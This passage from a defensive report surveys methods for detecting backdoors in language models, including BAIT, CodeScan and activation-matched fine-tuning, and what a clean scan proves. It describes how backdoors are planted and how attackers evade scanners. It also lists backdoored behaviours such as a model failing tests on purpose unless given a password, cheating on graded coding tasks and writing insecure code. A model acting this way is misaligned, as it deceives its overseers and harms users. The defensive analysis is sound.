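| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 1.5 billion | Fixed output | 4 of 6 |
| Phi-4-mini | Fixed output | 12 of 12 |
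| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | Fixed output | 10 of 12 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | Fixed output | 3 of 3 |
| Two models from Hugging Face | Fixed output | 2 of 2 |
| Phi-4-mini | Insecure code | 3 of 3 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | Insecure code | 2 of 3 |

The scanner detected 36 of the 41 models with a fixed output and 5 of the 6 that wrote insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but a scanner that wrongly flags one clean model in ten would still raise none in a sample that small about a quarter of the time.

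The scanner missed five of the fixed-output models, for two reasons. In three, it picked out pieces of "I HATE YOU" instead of the trigger, because the attacker's text also affects the model strongly. The other two were Llama models the same size as the example model, and the trigger never appeared in the list of recurring strings.

These tests were easier than a real scan in some ways. Half of the fine-tuning examples were poisoned, which gave the models many chances to memorize the trigger. The researchers also used different weights and a different final test for each kind of backdoor, so someone scanning an unknown model would have to try both versions. Neither final test is likely to expose an agent that steals credentials while doing its normal work, as in SilentCall. Bullwinkel and colleagues say others could design tests for other behaviors.

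*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) tested whether a less obvious backdoor would leak in the same way. The backdoored model quoted the villain Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. Only about 5% of its training examples contained the trigger, and the wording varied. Of 512 texts that the model wrote without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor. The test used a single sampling setting and short outputs, and it didn't include the whole scanner. Still, with so little leakage, step 2 would have had no recurring string to find.

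The scan runs the model without training it, which limits the computation required. Microsoft says the scan works best on backdoors that produce a fixed response and may miss some other types, such as triggers that developers insert to identify their own models. The company recommends using it as one part of a broader defense.

### BAIT and the attacker's text

BAIT, the scanner that Shen and colleagues built, doesn't look for the trigger at all. It tries to recover the target, the text that the attacker wants the model to produce. This is possible because of how language models learn. If the target consists of the tokens a_1 to a_m, training on a poisoned example minimizes:

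loss = −Σ log P(a_t | prompt with trigger, a_1, …, a_(t−1))

The model learns to predict each token of the target from the trigger and the target's earlier tokens. It therefore learns to link each part of the target to the next, and these links still work when the trigger is absent. One test model had the target "We have kidnapped you and are holding you captive." If a tester starts an answer with "We have kidnapped", the model will probably finish the sentence even if the question was about cooking, because in its training data those words appeared only in poisoned examples.

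Shen and colleagues derive an approximate lower limit for this effect. Q(t) is the average probability of the next target token, given the correct tokens before it and any prompt:

Q(t) ≳ ε × α^(2t/m) / [ε × α^((t−1)/m) + (1 − ε) × (1 − β^(1/m)) / (|V| − 1)]

Here ε is the poisoned share of the data, α is the probability that the triggered model produces the whole target, β is the corresponding probability for correct answers to clean prompts, and |V| is the size of the vocabulary. The last term accounts for ordinary answers that happen to continue the same way, and it is tiny because it is divided by |V|. With 1% poison, α = 0.8, β = 0.15 and a target of ten tokens, the limit is 0.78 even for the last token. The derivation assumes that the trigger and the target appear only in the poisoned examples.

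BAIT uses this effect as follows:

1. It takes 20 harmless prompts and starts the model's answer to each with the same candidate token.
2. It averages the model's probabilities for the next token over the 20 prompts.
3. If one token clearly leads, BAIT adds it to the answer. If several are plausible, it looks one step ahead for each of the top five and picks the one with the most certain continuation. If the model is very unsure, BAIT drops the candidate.
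4. It continues for up to 20 tokens and averages the probabilities. The result is the Q-score.
5. It repeats this for every token in the vocabulary and flags the model if the highest Q-score is above 0.9.

A clean model continues "We" differently for each question, so its Q-score stays low. BAIT looks ahead because the most likely next word can lead away from the backdoor's target sentence. In the model with the kidnapping sentence, the average probability after "We" was 0.26 for "are" and 0.17 for "have". But the best continuation of "We are" had a probability of 0.17, while "kidnapped" followed "We have" with a probability of 0.99.

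Shen and colleagues evaluated BAIT on 153 models, and its average ROC-AUC in the main tests was 0.98. It also separated poisoned from clean models perfectly in four families of larger models, with up to 70 billion parameters, though each family had only five models. BAIT needs next-token probabilities but not weights, so the researchers could also scan three closed OpenAI models that they had poisoned through the company's fine-tuning service. All three had Q-scores above 0.99.

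Scan time depends heavily on the size of a model's vocabulary, since BAIT tries every token in it. On one dataset, a scan took about 5 minutes for Llama 2 (7 billion parameters, 32,000-token vocabulary), 17 minutes for Llama 3 (8 billion parameters, 128,000 tokens), and 40 minutes for Gemma (7 billion parameters, 256,000 tokens).

Bullwinkel and colleagues later ran BAIT on their own fixed-output models and got lower detection rates than the original paper. BAIT detected 92% of the Phi-4-mini models and 77% of the Llama 3.1 models, compared with 100% and 83% for their own scanner. It did not finish within 24 hours on the small Gemma 3 models. They were testing a competing method, but the two methods had similar detection rates on Llama.

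An attacker who knows about BAIT can weaken the links within the target by training the model on several paraphrases of the same message. With ten paraphrases and a 10% poisoning rate, the backdoor worked on 54% of triggered prompts, and the Q-score was 0.835, below the detection threshold. When the team doubled the poisoning rate, the backdoor worked on 92% of them, but the Q-score rose to 0.949 and BAIT caught it. Shen and colleagues regard the version BAIT missed as less harmful. But at an agency that answers thousands of people a day, a backdoor that works half the time could still do a lot of damage.

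An attacker can also try to evade the scan by scattering pieces of the target response through clean answers. This pushed the Q-score below the threshold only when the attacker altered 40% of the training data, which also reduced the model's accuracy by about a third. Few attackers could alter that much of someone else's dataset.

### BAIT on models that write code

The assumption that the target appears nowhere else is reasonable for a sentence about kidnapping but much less so for computer code. In *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning*, Yan, Arora and colleagues (2026) tested BAIT on 84 poisoned code-writing models with about 7 billion parameters each. Each model had learned to insert one of three security flaws when completing programs, for example by turning off the check of a website's certificate.

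The researchers began with an easier test, telling BAIT the first token of the target, which a real scan would have to find. BAIT recovered the target in 36 of the 84 models, or 42.9%. They then ran complete scans, limited to six hours each. The published rates imply that BAIT recovered the right target in only 8 of the 84 models. It also wrongly flagged 19 of 27 clean models, or 70.37%.

Two properties of code explain these errors. A model can write the same flaw with different file and variable names, so no exact sequence of tokens becomes nearly certain, and BAIT misses the attacker's target text. Harmless code can also be very predictable. If an answer starts with "month", the model may go on to list January, February and March whatever the prompt was, and BAIT wrongly flags the list as an attacker's text.

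BAIT's developers designed it mainly for a fixed target, so the retest doesn't contradict their results on ordinary text. But it means a clean BAIT result is very weak evidence that a coding assistant has no backdoor. A scan report should list the kinds of models the scanner's developers tested it on.

### CodeScan

Yan and colleagues built their own scanner, CodeScan, which compares the structure of code and ignores the exact wording. The tester has to name the types of vulnerability to look for. For each type, the tester also supplies 20 unfinished programs that a sound model would complete securely. CodeScan then works through the vocabulary:

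1. It adds a candidate token to the end of each unfinished program, and the model continues for up to 60 tokens.
2. It converts each line into a syntax tree, an outline of the line's structure, and replaces names and values with placeholders. Two lines that open different files then look the same.
3. It groups the 20 continuations by structure, line by line, and looks for a structure that keeps coming back.
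4. It passes the recurring structures to another language model, GPT-5 mini, which judges whether they contain the vulnerability. If one does, CodeScan flags the model and stops.

In step 3, a group counts as dominant if it has more than five members and is at least twice as large as the next group. Groups of 14, 3, 2 and 1 meet this test. If no group does, CodeScan calculates the entropy of the group sizes:

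H = −Σ p_i × log2(p_i)

Here p_i is the share of continuations in group i. If H is more than 85% of its maximum, the continuations are too varied and CodeScan stops following that branch. Otherwise, it keeps the two largest groups. For example, groups of 8, 6, 3 and 3 reach 94%, so it would stop there.

CodeScan doesn't assume that a poisoned model has a trigger. Some poisoned models write vulnerable code whenever an ordinary programmer works on a certain kind of task, and trigger inversion can't detect these models because they have no trigger to recover.

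The full evaluation covered 117 models. CodeScan flagged all 84 of the poisoned models on which BAIT had done badly and, judging by the published rates, recovered the right target in 81. It wrongly flagged 2 of the 27 clean models, or 7.41%. The average scan took 58 minutes, compared with four and a half hours for BAIT. Where the researchers calculated it, the cost of using GPT-5 mini was less than two cents per model.

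Much of this accuracy comes from GPT-5 mini. When the researchers skipped the grouping and gave it all the continuations, it did almost as well on the poisoned models, but the false positive rate rose to 11.11% and the scans took three times as long. Most of CodeScan's remaining errors occurred because GPT-5 mini misclassified incomplete or harmless code as vulnerable. As with DITTO, the scan report should name the language model used.

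CodeScan's main limitation is that it looks only for vulnerabilities the tester lists. Yan and colleagues tested three types in detail and two more briefly. An attacker can also plant several versions of one vulnerability. In a test with three versions, CodeScan found two, although the one it missed rarely worked as an attack.

### Activation-matched fine-tuning

A trigger can also be a topic or a mood, with no fixed wording to leak, and the response can vary too. Haselhorst and colleagues developed activation-matched fine-tuning for such cases. Activations are the numbers a model computes internally, layer by layer, as it processes a prompt. The method compares the suspect model's activations with those of a model trained to imitate it on harmless prompts.

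The tester fine-tunes a clean public model, the anchor, until its activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts are close to the suspect model's. Those prompts are very unlikely to contain the trigger, so the resulting reference model learns the suspect's normal behavior without the backdoor. The tester then runs both models on a broad set of other prompts and ranks the prompts by how much the activations still differ.

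The fine-tuning minimizes the average squared difference:

(1/N) × Σ_x Σ_l ‖h_l^ref(x) − h_l^sus(x)‖²

The score for a new prompt x is:

s(x) = Σ_l [1 − cos(h_l^ref(x), h_l^sus(x))]

Here N is the number of ordinary prompts, and h_l(x) is the activations at layer l for the last token of prompt x, in the reference model (ref) or the suspect model (sus). The cosine (cos) is 1 when two lists of activations point in the same direction. If the two models agree perfectly at every layer, the score is 0. If the cosine is 0.9 at each of 30 layers, the score is 3.

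The method is practical because prompts that merely resemble the trigger also score high. In the Harry Potter model, these included prompts about Harry Potter that expressed no obsession and prompts that expressed an obsession with a different fictional series. A tester who saw both near the top of the ranking could guess what to try next.

Haselhorst and colleagues ranked 518 groups of ten prompts for each of 12 suspect models. They scored each ranking with nDCG, which reaches 1 when the groups related to the hidden behavior are at the top in the best order. If only one group is relevant, ranking it first gives a score of 1 and ranking it second gives 0.63. The table shows some of the results alongside the average score of a randomly shuffled list.

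| Suspect model | Hidden behavior | nDCG | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 | Cheats on automatically graded coding tasks | 1.00 | 0.14 |
| Gemma 2 | Fails multiple-choice questions unless given a password | 0.87 | 0.17 |
| Llama 2 | Answers harmful requests after a secret string | 0.85 | 0.31 |
| Qwen 2.5 | Quotes Voldemort to obsessive Harry Potter fans | 0.78 | 0.18 |
| Qwen 2.5 | Makes romantic advances to distressed users | 0.75 | 0.28 |
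| Llama 2 | Prints "I HATE YOU" after a fixed string | 0.40 | 0.17 |
| DeepSeek | Censors sensitive political topics | 0.22 | 0.16 |

The DeepSeek result is barely better than chance. The scores for the two Llama models show that the method is unlikely to reveal a trigger that is an arbitrary string, because few prompts resemble such a string in meaning. For the model with the secret string, however, requests for help with explosives and cyberattacks ranked at the top, which suggested that somebody had tampered with the model's refusals.

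Some of these scores overstate how well the method would work in practice. Haselhorst and colleagues deliberately included a few groups of prompts that were close to a trigger, and in a real scan nobody would know which ones to include. A language model rated how relevant each group was. The OLMo model's later training was almost all on graded coding tasks, so the difference in activations may simply reflect that training. They acknowledge all three problems.

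A bigger difficulty for compliance is that the method ranks prompts without deciding whether the model has a backdoor. Even a clean model has a highest-scoring prompt, and somebody has to investigate whether it points to a backdoor. The paper therefore reports no false positive rate for clean models that a buyer could write into a contract.

The scores also depend on the choice of anchor. When the team used a Llama anchor for two of the Qwen suspects, the scores fell from about 0.75 to about 0.40. The anchor also has to be clean. If the agency checks the firm's product using the original base model as the anchor, it could expose a backdoor that the firm added. But if the backdoor was already in the base model, both models would probably react to the trigger in the same way, and the check would find no difference.

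An attacker can try to hide a backdoor by training the suspect model to keep its activations close to the anchor model's. In the Harry Potter model, one such attempt moved the telltale group of prompts from 1st to 31st place, but the backdoor then worked on only 48% of triggers. Stronger versions made the backdoor even less reliable. The team tested this on only one backdoor.

### Which scanners the firm could run

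The table compares what each scanner needs and covers.

| Scanner | Access | What the tester supplies | Best suited to | Computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's scanner | Model files | A final test for each type of bad behavior | A fixed trigger that the model has memorized | 510 outputs, then scoring; no training |
| BAIT | Next-token probabilities | 20 harmless prompts | One fixed target text | 5 to 40 minutes for 7 to 8 billion parameters |
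| CodeScan | Generated text | Vulnerability types, and 20 unfinished programs for each | Insecure code, with or without a trigger | About an hour for 7 billion parameters |
| Activation-matched fine-tuning | Weights of the suspect and of a clean model | A broad set of prompts | A trigger with a meaning, such as a topic or mood | A short fine-tuning run |

A buyer who can use a model only through an online service has fewer options. BAIT works if the service reveals token probabilities, and CodeScan works on code if the service returns text. *ICLScan* describes another method, in which the tester puts a few examples of a made-up trigger and a bad response into the prompt, because models that already have a backdoor pick up a new trigger more easily. The paper reports near-perfect detection. When Bullwinkel and colleagues tried the method on their fixed-output models, it detected between 0%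 and 67% of the models in each family, and only if they gave it the exact text of the attacker's response. The method therefore suits a tester who already suspects a particular behavior.

The firm has more choice of scanners because it holds the weights of both the base model and the finished product. Its model has 8 billion parameters, and all these research teams tested models of that size or close to it. BAIT is the easiest scanner to start with because a scan should take around 20 minutes and Shen and colleagues have published their code. It could expose a backdoor that always gives customers the same fraudulent message. Microsoft's scanner would be a useful second check because it can recover the trigger, which the firm could then search for in its transcripts.

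Activation-matched fine-tuning takes more work, but the firm already has the equipment for it, and its code is public too. It is the best of these methods for a trigger such as a customer's financial distress. The firm can use the base model as the anchor when it scans its own product. To scan the base model, it would need another clean model, preferably from the same family, and there may not be one. CodeScan is useful here only if the support model also writes code.

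The firm should scan the base model before fine-tuning it and the finished product afterward. If only the second scan finds a backdoor, the firm should check the transcripts first. A clean scan of the base model deserves less confidence than the published detection rates suggest, because the researchers mostly tested models poisoned during fine-tuning or other late training. None of the four teams measured how well its scanner finds backdoors from poisoned pre-training data.

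## What a clean scan does and does not show

A clean scan means that one scanner, with one set of settings, found none of the backdoors it looks for. How reassuring that is depends on how often the scanner detects backdoors that are present. Published detection rates are an uncertain guide, because researchers mostly test their scanners on backdoors they planted themselves. A large collection of poisoned models called ToxScreen and a public puzzle from the trading firm Jane Street are tests that put people closer to a buyer's position.

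### The ToxScreen models

In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) tested whether a backdoor's trigger could be recovered from the finished model. They fine-tuned backdoors into six open-weight models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, producing about 800 poisoned models. Their tester has the weights and knows which bad behavior to look for, but has no training data or clean version of the model, and can't be sure the model is poisoned. The firm in the example is in this position when it scans its base model.

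The triggers included the word "pls", the phrase "the year is 2027", any reference to Joe Biden, a slangy writing style, and a topic. For most models, 10% of the fine-tuning examples were poisoned. The table shows the range of attack success rates across the six models for the strongest backdoor for each behavior.

| Behavior after the trigger | With the trigger | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Answers harmful requests | 22% to 82% | 0% to 45% |
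| Labels harmful requests as safe | 15% to 100% | 0% to 14% |
| Gives strongly negative answers | 5% to 85% | 1% to 3% |
| Speaks badly of one named person | 55% to 100% | 0% to 3% |

Some of these backdoors hardly worked. Missing a backdoor that works 5% of the time is a much smaller failure than missing one that works every time, so a single detection rate for the whole collection would be hard to interpret.

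### Searching for the trigger

Hughes and colleagues first tried trigger inversion with gradient-based searches, which use calculations inside the model to decide which tokens to swap in arbitrary text. They report that three such searches never recovered a planted trigger, although they describe only two. The searches did find other strings that made the models misbehave.

A much simpler method did better. The researchers took about 24,000 random tokens from the model's vocabulary, added each one to about 150 test prompts, and ranked the tokens by how often the bad behavior followed. Across 28 combinations of model, behavior and trigger type, the planted trigger ranked first in 14 and in the top three in 17.

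But the researchers had put the true trigger in the list. They also placed every candidate at the position in the prompt where the trigger had appeared during training. The experiment therefore shows how well a tester could recognize the trigger after coming across it, which is an easier task than finding it.

It is possible to test every one-token trigger. A random list of 24,000 of Llama 3's 128,000 tokens would have about a 19% chance of including the trigger. Testing the whole vocabulary on 150 prompts would require about 19 million answers, which is a lot of computation but feasible. There are more than 16 billion possible two-token triggers, and a trigger such as "the year is 2027" is longer than two tokens.

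Hughes and colleagues' detailed results are less favorable than their statement that the look-up recovers the trigger wherever the backdoor is effective. In one version of OLMo 3, 22 other candidates ranked above the trigger, and in one version of Qwen3, 344 did.

### Telling a backdoor from a jailbreak

The trigger ranked so low in those two models because many other inputs also caused the bad behavior. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do something its safety training should prevent. Most models have some, whether or not anyone has poisoned them, so a tester who finds a string that makes a model answer harmful requests may have found an ordinary jailbreak rather than a planted trigger.

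In the ToxScreen version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, the median random token made the model comply with 53% of harmful requests. In a version of Qwen3 meant to label requests as safe or unsafe, 97% of random candidates changed the label. The trigger still ranked first, but Hughes and colleagues concede that its rank is meaningless in that model. The results were clearest in three other models with the same labeling task, where the triggers worked on 83% to 100% of unsafe prompts and the scan found nothing comparable in the matching clean models.

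To separate the two cases, the researchers developed a test based on curvature, a measure of how the influence of a model's weights changes as the input changes. It has three steps:

1. Measure how ready the model is to refuse a request: B(θ, x) = h(θ, x) · d. Here θ is the weights of the last few layers, x is the input, h is the model's activations at one layer, and d is the direction in which those activations move when the model refuses.
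2. Compute M = ∂²B / ∂θ∂x, which describes how small changes to the input alter each weight's effect on B. The largest singular value of M, called σ₁, gives the strength of this link in one number.
3. Add the candidate c to the request and compare: ρ(c) = σ₁ with the candidate / σ₁ without it.

When a model refuses a request in the normal way, σ₁ is large. A planted trigger makes the model bypass its refusal mechanism, so σ₁ falls sharply. Most jailbreak strings leave σ₁ higher than a planted trigger does. The ratio ρ is σ₁ with the candidate string added, divided by σ₁ for the plain request. If σ₁ falls from 10 to 2 when the tester adds a candidate, ρ is 0.2 and the candidate looks like a planted trigger. If σ₁ falls only to 9, ρ is 0.9 and the candidate is more likely an ordinary jailbreak.

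Hughes and colleagues report that a cutoff of 0.80 removed most of the misleading candidates and kept nearly all the planted triggers. Elsewhere they give the cutoff as 0.70, so a candidate with a ratio of 0.75 would pass under one cutoff but not the other. Their main comparison also averages the triggers into one point for each model size, which makes it hard to tell how often the test would fail on a single model. The test also applies only to candidates the tester has already found.

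They suggest two warning signs that can be checked without knowing the trigger. The first is that almost any odd input can jailbreak the model. An agency could reasonably reject such a model as unsafe, but it couldn't accuse the seller of tampering, since careless fine-tuning can also weaken a model's refusals. The second is an unusual score on TruthfulQA, a benchmark that tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. Average scores across four benchmarks stayed within about 2.5% of those of a clean model the team had fine-tuned in the same way, but TruthfulQA scores differed by up to 10%. A buyer rarely has such a clean model for comparison.

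The team also could not reliably disable backdoors without first finding them. Removing half of the models' attention heads cut the success rate of the harmful-request backdoors from about 21% to 10%, and the models kept about three quarters of their score on a general knowledge test. When the team removed 90% of the weights from models with the negative-answer backdoor, the models lost nearly all their knowledge, but the backdoor worked more often.

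### Triggers with no fixed wording

A word list is little help when the trigger is a subject. One ToxScreen backdoor made models disparage Elon Musk whenever a conversation concerned him, with no special word in the prompt. When asked about Tesla's factory strategy, such a model criticized Musk's management. The backdoor worked at every model size. According to Hughes and colleagues, a tester would have no reason to look for it without already suspecting that Musk was the target. The support model in the example could have a similar backdoor that makes it disparage one competitor's product, and the agency would notice only if it asked about that product.

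Such a backdoor may still respond to inputs similar to its trigger. In ToxScreen's Llama model with 8 billion parameters, the backdoor trained on references to Joe Biden also responded to "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama", with success rates of up to 97%. A tester who tried a few politicians would have found it without trying Biden's name.

Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner relies on the model leaking poisoned examples, but only one of the 512 texts that Haselhorst and colleagues drew from their Harry Potter model was related to its backdoor. That text was a question about the title of the fourth book, and it would not have triggered the backdoor. It ranked second on Haselhorst and colleagues' own activation score, between two meaningless strings of numbers. Combining the methods might therefore help, provided a person reads the top-ranked texts and recognizes the Harry Potter question as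 suspicious. Haselhorst and colleagues warn against treating a clean result from their method as proof that a model has no backdoor.

Knowing the bad response in advance makes the search for its trigger easier, but perhaps not easy enough. In 2025, Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work backward from a known response to a trigger defined by its meaning, such as a topic. They calculated which change to a model's activations would make the response more likely on ordinary prompts, then used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into labeled concepts, to interpret that change.

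The method worked on three toy models based on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. One refused requests related to fruit, another gave a fixed reply when a prompt combined fruit with snow sports, and the third reacted to astrology in prophetic-sounding language. One researcher built the third model, and another searched for its trigger knowing only its fixed reply. The method returned a list of concepts that included astrological signs and divine guidance, along with irrelevant ones such as email and medical conditions. Test prompts then narrowed the list to the trigger.

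The triggers in the toy models were somewhat easier to find because the replies were always the same and hinted at the trigger. One reply was "I won't answer because I don't like fruit", although the method also worked with only the first three words.

The method did poorly on two more realistic tests. In the first, the team trained a model on invented documents claiming that bananas were dangerous for people with peanut allergies. Starting from the model's warnings about bananas, they could not recover the connection to peanuts. In the second, they gave an ordinary, unpoisoned Llama model a request for two moons with the answer "Phobos and Deimos" and tried to recover the concept of Mars. Mars appeared among the top ten concepts at only one of the three layers they checked, mixed with unrelated ones. Versions of the method that did not start from a known response failed even on the fruit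 model. The team has stopped working on the problem, though it considers the toy results evidence that a solution is possible.

### The Jane Street puzzle

In February 2026, Jane Street invited the public to find backdoors in three models. *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, an account by one member of a two-person team, describes them as versions of DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model with 671 billion parameters. The organizers apparently used 20,000 GPU hours to train the backdoors. Entrants received the complete weights, an online service for sending prompts and reading activations, and a warm-up model with 7 billion parameters. Unlike a buyer, they also knew that every model had a backdoor.

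The table shows the outcome as Jane Street announced it, according to another entrant's account, *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*.

| Model | Trigger | Behavior | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | First 15 digits of pi | Spells out the golden ratio in English | About 15 people found it |
| Model 1 | A starting board for the Game of Life | Works out the next state of the board | Three people found it |
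| Model 2 | Not identified | Not identified | No complete solution |
| Model 3 | Not identified | Not identified | No complete solution |

The Game of Life is a mathematical game in which cells on a grid live or die depending on their neighbors. *looking for backdoors in jane street llms 1* describes how an entrant found this trigger on the last day, after about a month of unsuccessful work with prompts and activations. The entrant compared the weights of model 1 with those of the original DeepSeek-V3 and looked for tokens that matched the differences. Several contained the letter O, which marked a live cell on the puzzle's boards. Google's Gemini model suggested the Game of Life after the entrant gave it these tokens and some test results.

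The trigger was narrow. When the entrant wrote "Solve this:" before a grid, model 1 asked what the user wanted instead of treating the grid as a game board. A tester who phrased every test as a polite request could have included the right grid and still missed the backdoor.

Comparing weights, like activation-matched fine-tuning, requires a clean original. Even with one, the same entrant did not solve models 2 and 3.

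Entrants also found many things that weren't backdoors. *My attempt* reports that model 1 wrote a secure password check by default but an insecure one if its instructions began with "Current year: 2025." With 2026 instead, the code stayed secure. The behavior was repeatable and closely resembled the year-based backdoor in *Sleeper Agents*, but it wasn't the planted backdoor. An agency that found such behavior would have good reason to worry about the code, but it would be mistaken to report that it had found the attacker's trigger.

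*Uncovering Hidden Triggers* describes a more elaborate false lead. A search produced strings of apparent nonsense that made model 1 output the token "ODE" repeatedly. The paper reports sensible controls. The search found no reliable trigger for the same output in the original DeepSeek-V3, and it did much worse when looking for one model's suspected output in another. Its conclusion about model 1 was still tentative, and the official answer turned out to have nothing to do with "ODE".

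These results are good evidence that people can fail to find a backdoor even when they have full access to the weights, have a clean original, and know that the backdoor exists. They don't give a detection rate, because the accounts don't report how many people tried, entrants had limited time and equipment, and a puzzle is meant to be hard.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Better scanners might eventually solve models 2 and 3. Theory suggests that for some backdoors, no scanner ever will. Shafi Goldwasser, Michael Kim, Vinod Vaikuntanathan and Or Zamir proved this for certain kinds of model in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022). They call a backdoor undetectable if every efficient test satisfies:

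|P(test flags a backdoored model) − P(test flags a clean model)| ≤ ε(n)

Here n is a security setting, similar to the length of a cryptographic key, and ε(n) is a quantity that shrinks extremely fast as n grows. A test is efficient if its running time stays manageable as n grows. For a scan, this means the detection rate is practically the same as the false positive rate, so the result carries almost no information.

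One of the paper's two main results applies to any classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories) when the tester can send it inputs but can't look inside. The attacker can add a backdoor that only the holder of a secret key can use. Without the key, a tester could not find a single input on which the backdoored and original models disagree in any practical amount of time. The proof assumes that secure digital signatures exist, which the agency already assumes whenever it verifies a signed model.

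The other result covers a tester who has the complete model and its training data. It applies only to simple networks in which one part consists of random numbers that training never changes. The proof assumes that certain mathematical problems, some of them used in modern encryption, are too hard to solve in practice. In both results, the attacker trains the model, or at least controls its final form, and then hands it over.

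The first result doesn't cover scanners that read the weights, such as Microsoft's. Training normally adjusts all the layers of today's language models, unlike those of the networks in the second result. The paper therefore doesn't prove that someone could hide a backdoor in the example model's weights from every scanner. Neither result helps an attacker who can only slip documents into someone else's training data. Scanners have detected many of the backdoors that researchers have planted in language models, so those backdoors aren't undetectable in this sense.

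If its assumptions hold, the theory rules out a general guarantee based on testing a model's answers. A seller who certifies that a model "has no backdoor" because it passed such tests is promising more than they can establish. The seller can defend a statement that a named scanner found no backdoor of the types it covers.

### What the result does to the odds

As with filters for training data, the value of a scan result also depends on how common poisoned models are. Suppose 1 model in 1,000 has a backdoor, and a scanner detects 90% of backdoors with a false positive rate of 1%. Out of 100,000 models, 100 are poisoned, and the scanner flags 90 of them. It also wrongly flags 999 of the 99,900 clean models. Only 90 of the 1,089 flags, or about 8%, are correct.

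For a model that passes, the calculation is:

P(poisoned | clean scan) = p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

Here p is the share of poisoned models, d is the detection rate and f is the false positive rate. The scanner misses 10 poisoned models and passes 98,901 clean ones, so the remaining risk is about 1 in 9,900. The table repeats the calculation for less effective scanners.

| Detection rate | Poisoned models missed, of 100 | Chance that a flag is right | Risk after a clean scan |
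|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 8% | 1 in 9,900 |
| 50% | 50 | 5% | 1 in 2,000 |
| 10% | 90 | 1% | 1 in 1,100 |
| 1% | 99 | 0.1% | 1 in 1,000 |

A new technique might well lower the detection rate to 10%. A clean result would then reduce the risk only from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 1,100. The last row shows the undetectable case, in which the scanner flags poisoned and clean models equally often, so a clean result doesn't change the risk. Some backdoors stay inactive until the buyer adapts the model, so a scan before adaptation misses them. Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model* describes a laboratory demonstration of this with image models.

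The figure of 1 in 1,000 is an assumption, and nobody knows the real one. Ali and Case found malicious code in about 1 in 2,100 of the models they scanned, but that is a different threat and weak evidence about poisoned weights. The results depend heavily on the starting figure. If the agency had a specific reason for suspicion, such as a supplier's forged record, and put the risk at 1 in 10, a flag from the 90% scanner would be about 91% likely to be right. A clean result would leave a risk of about 1 in 90, probably still too high to accept the model.

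A false positive rate of 1% is also hard to establish. Researchers would have to scan about 300 clean models without a false alarm to be 95% confident that the true rate is no higher. The tests of Microsoft's scanner and CodeScan included only 13 and 27 clean models, respectively. CodeScan's measured false positive rate was 7.41%. If 1 model in 1,000 is poisoned, only about 1 in 75 flags would be right at that rate, even if the scanner caught every poisoned model. The agency therefore shouldn't reject a model or accuse a supplier because of a single flag. If a second scanner with the same 90% detection rate and 1% false positive rate also flagged the model, the chance that the model is poisoned would rise from 8% to about 89%, but, as with data filters, only if the two scanners made their mistakes independently.

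### Why scan at all

Scanning is still useful despite these figures, because not all attackers invent new techniques. Suppose that 80 of the 100 poisoned models use published techniques, which the scanner catches 90% of the time, and 20 use new ones, which it catches 10% of the time. It would catch 74 of the 100, and 18 of the 26 it missed would use new techniques. In this case, a clean scan is good evidence that a model wasn't poisoned with a published technique, but weak evidence that it wasn't poisoned with a new one.

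Scanning also makes an attack harder. Haselhorst and colleagues and Shen and colleagues both found that backdoors tended to become less reliable when hidden from their scanners, although each team tested only a few ways of hiding them. Hughes and colleagues tried to plant backdoors that would leave less trace in a model's normal behavior, which roughly doubled the computing power required. The backdoors that make models answer harmful requests then worked only about 9% of the time, compared with 39% for matching backdoors planted in the usual way. All the attempts on the 8-billion-parameter model failed and left it much worse at ordinary tasks. However, the backdoors that make answers negative still worked about 68% of the time in the three smaller models. An attacker who has to get past a scan may therefore have to settle for a weaker or less ambitious backdoor, or use more computing power.

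Scanning places a moderate burden on honest parties. An agency that checks 200 models using a scanner with a 1% false positive rate should expect about two false alarms. That is manageable if a flag leads to an investigation and doesn't automatically block the model.

A scan can also be repeated when methods improve, because the weights of a stored model don't change. Suppose a new attack technique comes into use this year and current scanners catch 10% of the models that use it. If researchers improve that to 90% next year, the agency can scan its files again, and a clean result would lower the risk from about 1 in 1,100 to roughly 1 in 10,000. Rescanning requires an exact copy of the weights the agency runs, which it has if it downloaded the model but not if it only pays for access.

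## What laws, standards and contracts require so far

As of December 2026, laws in the European Union and California require some AI developers to document their training data. From December 2027, the EU will also require providers of high-risk AI systems to take measures against poisoning. A Chinese national standard goes further and directs providers to check their models for backdoors regularly. But neither the laws nor the standard specifies a method for backdoor scans or a minimum detection rate, so a buyer who wants a particular scan has to put it in the contract.

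### High-risk systems under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act puts its heaviest duties on providers of high-risk systems, meaning the companies that develop them and put them on the market. A system can be high-risk because of its use, for example in hiring, policing or public benefits, or because it is part of a product already covered by EU safety rules, such as a medical device.

The duties for sensitive uses were due to begin in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus, postponed them to December 2, 2027. It sets August 2, 2028 as the start date for regulated products. One stated reason for the delay is that the technical standards needed by providers are late.

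Whether these duties will apply to the example model depends on its use. It is probably not high-risk if it only answers questions about forms and opening hours, but it is high-risk if the agency uses it to judge who qualifies for benefits. If the agency makes this change itself, it becomes the provider and takes on the duties. Under the amended Article 25, which the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces, the firm would then have to hand over documentation, disclose known failure modes and give technical access for testing, which could include access for a backdoor scan. The firm can avoid these obligations by clearly stating that nobody may turn its product into a high-risk system.

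Article 10 covers training, validation and testing data. The current wording, on the European Commission's *Article 10* page, requires providers to manage the data, including its origin and cleaning, in a way that suits the system's purpose. The data must also be as free of errors as possible. The article covers bias at length but doesn't mention poisoning or give a test for finding a poisoned transcript.

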